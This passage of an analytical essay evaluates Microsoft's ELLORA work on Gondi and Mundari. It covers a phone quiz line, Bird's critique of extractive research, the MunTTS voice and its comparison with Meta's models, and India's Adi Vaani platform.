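The line reached 557 people, of whom 313 answered every question correctly, 104 of them on their first call. Since people could retry the questions and nobody tested them beforehand, it is unclear how much they learnt. Only about 8% of users were women, which is a serious failing for a public information service. A follow-up survey found that 22 of 113 respondents had been unable to vote because they had no voter card, a problem the authorities could act on.

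In an earlier campaign about land rights, Learn2Earn had spread from 17 callers to over 17,000 in about seven weeks. The Gondi line did not spread like this. It had 49 callers on a typical day while the team was recruiting, and three afterwards, though the election was also over by then. The two versions of the study differ on how the successful callers heard about the line. According to the 2020 version, it was mostly by word of mouth, but according to the 2022 version, it was mostly through the team's recruiting. The 2022 account fits the sudden drop in callers better.

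### How far the team's reply answers Bird

Bird had asked where the finished tools were that communities actually used. The 2022 study acknowledges that the Gondi work falls short of this standard, since none of it reached scale or lasting use. Microsoft no longer updates the code for one of the tools, *INMT-Lite*. According to the notice on its page, the code has been read-only since 19 December 2025, though people can still copy it.

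The researchers argue that their work exploited no one, since each step left something the community could use. They support this with five conditions for keeping a language in use, taken from the linguists Lewis and Simons.

| Condition | The team's example | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| People have uses for the language | The translation model could put web pages into Gondi | No sign of regular use |
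| People can learn it | INMT-Lite suggests words translators may not know | Tested on three people |
| People have a reason to use it | The phone quiz paid Gondi speakers | Calls soon dried up |
| Policy supports it | Children's books could help bring Gondi into schools | Printed copies went to schools |
| It has its own role beside larger languages | The dictionary helps Gonds from different states communicate | The standard words may not match anyone's dialect |

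The books are the team's best answer to Bird because children could read them even if nobody had ever trained a model on the sentences. The value of the other examples depends more on what might happen later, and the phone line partly supports Bird's worry about extraction. People called to learn about an election, and the researchers describe the callers' phone numbers as "an important dataset" of speakers to contact for future work.

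Bird also applies these five conditions, but more strictly. He warns that people will return to the dominant language if a tool only repeats what they can already do in it. This happened with Adivasi Radio, which offered stories and news in Gondi as well as sentences to translate. Most users were bilingual and accustomed to having much more to read in Hindi, and they took little interest.

A project can leave something useful behind without letting people lead. The researchers say that the Gond community and non-profit organisations led the work as far as possible, but the non-profits seem to have had more say than the community. Some Gonds asked for a way to translate at home, but there is no evidence that the community asked for a translation model. The Idu Mishmi came closer to what Bird has in mind when they turned down the researchers' list and asked for a dictionary.

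But the Gondi dictionary also shows a difficulty with Bird's position. The people at the workshops wanted a single standard language and got one. They were mostly bilingual and educated, and the researchers later worried that people who spoke only Gondi would have to accept a standard chosen by the intellectuals in their community. Bird recognises the danger, writing that "no community speaks with a single voice", but his principle of following the community's plan doesn't settle whose plan to follow.

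The researchers wonder whether outsiders could use their "perceived neutrality" to settle such disagreements. This seems unwise for a team that is also building a translation model, since a single standard would make its work much easier. The team would do better to include people who speak only Gondi in the discussions and to keep all eight words for water.

The researchers also argue that doing nothing is ethically dubious, because people then have to learn a bigger language to use the internet. Bird agrees that technologists shouldn't give up on Indigenous languages, so the disagreement is over how to work. On that question, the Gondi results support him more than the team's reply suggests. The book workshop, where speakers sat together and argued over words, produced the best-rated sentences and the most useful product. It was also faster, with 20 people translating about 8,000 sentences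 in ten days, while Adivasi Radio took four months to gather 10,105 usable ones from 164 people.

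## Are small dedicated projects still needed? The evidence from Mundari

Workshops like the one for the Gondi books take a lot of effort for each language, and ELLORA has reached only three languages in about ten years. Meta has released speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, and the Indian government runs a translation platform for tribal languages. If systems like these already serve Mundari speakers well, a separate project is hard to justify.

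The argument for scale is mostly about cost. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that collecting speech in small languages is expensive and brings researchers little credit, and nobody is going to run a separate project like ELLORA for each of thousands of languages. A massively multilingual model (one model, or family of models, for hundreds or thousands of languages) spreads the cost because it can apply what it learns from one language to others. Meta's models are free to download, and speakers of an unsupported language can try adding it with a handful of recordings and transcripts.

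The argument for small projects is that a model can't learn words and pronunciations that nobody has written down or recorded. Somebody has to create that data with speakers, and speakers have to check the results. Meta's researchers accept much of this. They worked with local organisations that recruited and paid speakers, and they released recordings in over 300 languages, averaging 10 hours each. The two sides agree that local data matters but differ over whether a language also needs its own project and models.

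### From a vocabulary game to a translation model

The Mundari work began in 2018, when Microsoft sponsored a study with IIT Kharagpur on what the community needed to keep its language alive. Microsoft doesn't report what the study found, so it is unclear whether Mundari speakers asked for translation software or the researchers suggested it. The project started with a simple vocabulary game to help schoolchildren learn Mundari. Community members, led by professors from IIT Kharagpur, then translated Hindi sentences by hand, and Microsoft developed INMT, a tool that suggests words, to speed this up. In January 2023 Microsoft said it was working on translation, speech recognition and a synthetic voice.

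*Too Brittle To Touch* (2022), by a Microsoft team that included Bali and Choudhury, had already reported results for translation. The team had 10,000 Hindi–Mundari sentence pairs from IIT Kharagpur, which it divided into training and test sets. A model trained from scratch on this data scored 0.1 BLEU, which is useless. When the team instead fine-tuned mT5, the multilingual model it also used for Gondi, it scored 15.9.

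This is the most useful result in the Mundari work, and it supports the case for both large multilingual models and small dedicated projects. The local sentences were no use without mT5, the multilingual model, but mT5 had not been trained on any Mundari until the team supplied them. Mundari also shares the Devanagari script with Hindi, which probably helped.

The score is probably too high, as the paper warns, because the test sentences were very similar to the training sentences. The tests covered only translation into Mundari. They also relied on automatic scores, so it is hard to know what a Mundari speaker would think of the output.

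The team tried two ways of shrinking the model to run offline:

- **Distillation.** The fine-tuned model translated 500,000 Hindi sentences, and a smaller model learned to imitate it. BLEU rose to 18.2, but chrF, a score that compares characters, fell from 33.7 to 32.7. The apparent improvement may not be real.
- **Quantization.** The team stored the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, which cut its size to about a third. BLEU barely changed, at 15.7, but chrF fell to 29.3.

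The authors said they were releasing small offline models and would soon release the Mundari sentences. But ELLORA's list of tools has only *MunTTS*, the synthetic voice.

The speech recognition model seems never to have appeared. Karya's *Building a TTS Engine for Mundari, one of India’s most vulnerable languages* (2023) says that GIZ, the German development agency, had asked for one, but then describes a synthetic voice without explaining the change. The recordings would have been a poor basis for speech recognition anyway, because a synthetic voice needs many hours of one person speaking clearly, whereas a recogniser has to work for many people and accents, and in noisy rooms.

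### Making the voice

Varun Gumma and colleagues describe the voice in *MunTTS*. They started with 100,000 Hindi sentences from Karya, picked 20,000 at random and had people translate them into the Mundari of Jharkhand. Translators were to favor fluency over faithfulness to the Hindi when the two conflicted. Other native speakers then checked the translations.

Six men and six women auditioned online by reading aloud. Native speakers scored their reading and pronunciation, and the team chose one man, Roshan, and one woman, the anthropologist Meenakshi Munda. The two recorded in a studio-quality room, using Karya's app, and earned 8 rupees a recording. Payment per sentence had failed for Gondi translation, but it was less risky here because the team had chosen both speakers carefully and reading mistakes are easy to hear.

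The result was 26,868 recordings of 15,656 unique sentences, totaling 27.51 hours. At 8 rupees per recording, the speakers' fees come to about 215,000 rupees, or roughly $2,600. Translators, staff and the studio cost extra, but a good set of recordings for a small language need not be very expensive. Training took no more than five days on a single graphics processor.

Munda made 19,866 of the recordings, or about 74%. That is more than the number of unique sentences, so she must have read some sentences more than once. Unless the team kept repeat recordings of a sentence together when dividing the data, the model was probably trained on some of the test sentences, which would make its scores slightly too high.

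Karya's page, however, says that people in 15 villages translated 60,000 Hindi sentences and that the two speakers recorded all of them. If the paper's figures are right, the speakers can't have recorded that many. The 60,000 may be a total or a target for translation, recognition and the voice together, with the 20,000 set aside for the voice, but the two papers account for at most 30,000 translated sentences. The number may instead come from a mix-up with Gondi, since Microsoft reports 60,000 Gondi–Hindi pairs. The paper's figures are safer because it breaks them down by speaker.

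### How a VITS model turns text into sound

The team's best voice uses VITS, which converts text to sound with a single model. Older systems often used one model to produce an intermediate description of the sound and a second to turn that description into audio.

VITS trains on recordings paired with their text. One part of the model compresses each recording into a sequence of numbers that describe how it sounds, and another learns to rebuild the sound wave from those numbers. A third part learns to predict similar numbers from the text, which requires matching stretches of sound to letters and learning how long each should last. A separate network learns to distinguish the rebuilt audio from real recordings, and the model improves by learning to produce audio that this network classifies as real.

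After training, the model generates speech from text without a recording. It predicts how long each sound in a sentence should last, then predicts the numbers and converts them into a sound wave. The team trained one version on audio with about 22,000 measurements a second and another on audio with about 44,000, which captures finer detail.

### How natural it sounds

Five native speakers listened on headphones and rated each sample for naturalness. The test used 100 sentences, 26 in the man's voice and 74 in the woman's. The table gives mean opinion scores, the averages of the ratings.

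| Voice | All sentences | Male voice |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings (44,000) | 4.58 | 4.47 |
| Human recordings (22,000) | 4.62 | 4.59 |
| MunTTS, VITS (44,000) | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| MunTTS, VITS (22,000) | 3.04 | 2.65 |
| XTTS v2, as released | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Meta's Mundari voice | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| XTTS v2, fine-tuned on Mundari | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The best MunTTS voice is clearly less natural than a person but much better than the alternatives. The male version is weaker, probably because it was trained on far fewer recordings. XTTS v2, a multilingual voice model that supports Hindi but not Mundari, paused too long between words and sometimes added random Hindi words at the end. Fine-tuning made it produce nonsense, possibly because the new training overwrote what it had learned before. The fine-tuned model's score of 0.05 looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair measure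 of XTTS's ability.

The low averages, which are below 1, should be impossible on the scale the paper describes, which runs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Perhaps raters could give zero to speech they couldn't understand, or the team counted missing ratings as zero. The order of the voices is probably right, but it would be unwise to compare 3.69 with scores from other studies.

### Whether the comparison with Meta is fair

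Meta's voice comes from its Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) project, which built voices for more than 1,100 languages. The gap between 0.79 and 3.69 is weaker evidence for small projects than its size suggests.

Meta's voice reads Mundari in Odia script, so the researchers automatically converted the test sentences from Devanagari. Any mismatch in spelling could have made the voice mispronounce words. The Odia script also suggests that Meta's recordings came from Odisha, so the voice may have a different dialect from the Jharkhand Mundari in the test. MMS data is also mostly religious, as Keren and colleagues acknowledge, which makes it poor training for everyday sentences. A fairer test would add sentences written by people in Odisha and use listeners from both states to rate the speech.

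Meta's voice is also male only, so the closest comparison is with the MunTTS male voice, at 3.39. That is still a large lead.

A second measure, mel-cepstral distortion, has its own bias. It measures how far synthetic speech differs from a reference recording, so lower scores are better. For the male voice, MunTTS scored 7.27 and Meta's system scored 15.13. But the reference recordings were of Roshan, whose voice MunTTS was trained to copy, and another man could score badly even if he spoke perfect Mundari.

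MMS trained a separate VITS model for each language, so Meta's Mundari voice is itself a small Mundari model, and the test can't show that dedicated models beat shared ones. But the voice made with Jharkhand speakers, from varied sentences in their usual script, suited Jharkhand Mundari far better than the one made from whatever recordings were available. This supports making data with speakers, which is the stronger half of the case for small projects.

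### Meta's newer speech recognition

Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, recognises speech but does not produce it. Its supported languages include neither Mundari nor Idu Mishmi, though they do include Digaro-Mishmi, a separate language. The only variety it lists as Gondi is Adilabad, in Telugu script, but it also lists Koya, Maria and Far Western Muria, which linguists often treat as forms of Gondi. Most of the Gondi that ELLORA collected is in Devanagari.

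Meta reports that its largest model gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages it supports. This is impressive, but it doesn't show how well the model handles any particular language. It also leaves out languages that nobody tests, as does the worst-off-first rule for choosing models.

Mundari speakers could still add their language by giving the model a few recordings with transcripts. The model already covers Ho, a closely related language, which might help. But Keren and colleagues say this method can't yet match full training, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on Mundari. The method may be good enough for searching an archive of recordings, though probably not for transcribing a patient's description of symptoms.

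### Adi Vaani and other state platforms

India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched Adi Vaani on 1 September 2025, with Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi as its first languages. IIT Delhi led the consortium that built it, with BITS Pilani, IIIT Hyderabad, IIIT Naya Raipur and the tribal research institutes of five states. According to IANS, by November 2026 Adi Vaani translated text in nine languages and offered speech translation, video subtitles and more than 300 language primers.

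The platform combines the two approaches. It adapts large multilingual translation models, including Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB), according to the information portal Vikaspedia. But native speakers contribute the words, sentences and recordings, and language experts check them before training.

| | Target | Collected by 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | About 100,000 sentence pairs per language | About 1.39 million sentences across ten languages |
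| Speech | 100 hours per language | About 300 hours in total |

The text collection averages 139,000 sentences a language, although some languages may have far fewer and the factsheet doesn't give the number of sentences with translations. Speech collection is well behind, at less than a third of the target if it covers the same ten languages. Even so, the state has collected far more text than ELLORA did.

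Few people use Adi Vaani so far. It has over 35,000 Android downloads and about 6,500 monthly users, roughly one for every 3,400 speakers of its first four languages. The government wants to put hundreds of tribal languages online, according to Hindustan Times' *AdiVaani* (2026), but the platform works with only 13. The government also plans to turn it into a national repository for dictionaries and research on tribal languages, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre plans national repository to preserve tribal languages* (2026).

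BHASHINI, the government's broader language platform, has over 350 models and had the same shortage of data. Its head, Amitabh Nag, said in IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026) that fieldworkers showed people pictures, recorded their descriptions and had these translated. This is a sensible alternative to translating from Hindi because people describing a picture are less likely to copy Hindi phrasing. State governments now also run data collection campaigns, some paid and some unpaid.

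There seems to be no independent test of Adi Vaani's translations. *Findings of the MMLoSo 2025 Shared Task on Machine Translation* (Singh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest thing to one, a competition that IIT Delhi helped to run. Eighteen teams built systems for the platform's first four languages, but nobody tested the app itself.

The organisers added up scores across all four languages, so there is no separate result for Mundari. The winner scored 319 out of a possible 400 on the part of the test used for the public rankings, but only 212 on the hidden part. Some teams had evidently tuned their systems too closely to the public part. About 8% of the test sentences also appeared in the training data.

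Mundari is difficult for these systems because it builds long words from several parts. The 20,000 Mundari training sentences contained about 63,000 different words, compared with 35,000 in their Hindi translations, so a model has only one or two examples of many Mundari words to learn from.

All four teams that described their methods started with a multilingual model and trained it on the local sentences. The same approach worked best for Bhili in *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (Singh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), where a small version of NLLB, fine-tuned on a new collection of 110,000 sentences, beat the other models tested. Newer general-purpose models may have narrowed the gap. For translation, though, a small project now has little reason to build its own model from scratch. It does more good by supplying sentences and finding speakers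 to check the output.

### Whether anyone uses ELLORA's data

There is no public evidence that Adi Vaani or any other system uses ELLORA's Mundari or Gondi data. IIIT Naya Raipur worked with both ELLORA and Adi Vaani, but this doesn't show that any data passed between them. The government's factsheet credits the state research institutes and AdiKosh, a channel for contributions from speakers.

The Mundari sentences from IIT Delhi also seem to be new, though accounts of their origin differ. Singh and Kumar say teachers and language activists translated them from Hindi and a separate group from the same communities checked them. The competition paper lists websites, Wikipedia and the ministry as sources for what looks like the same collection, and mentions expert translation only for Bhili. Neither account mentions ELLORA, Microsoft or Karya.

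If nobody has reused ELLORA's recordings, that is a waste. The 27.5 hours of Mundari would meet more than a quarter of Adi Vaani's speech target for one language, although the platform would still need many more speakers. A few of the recordings, with their transcripts, would also be enough to try Mundari in Meta's speech recogniser.
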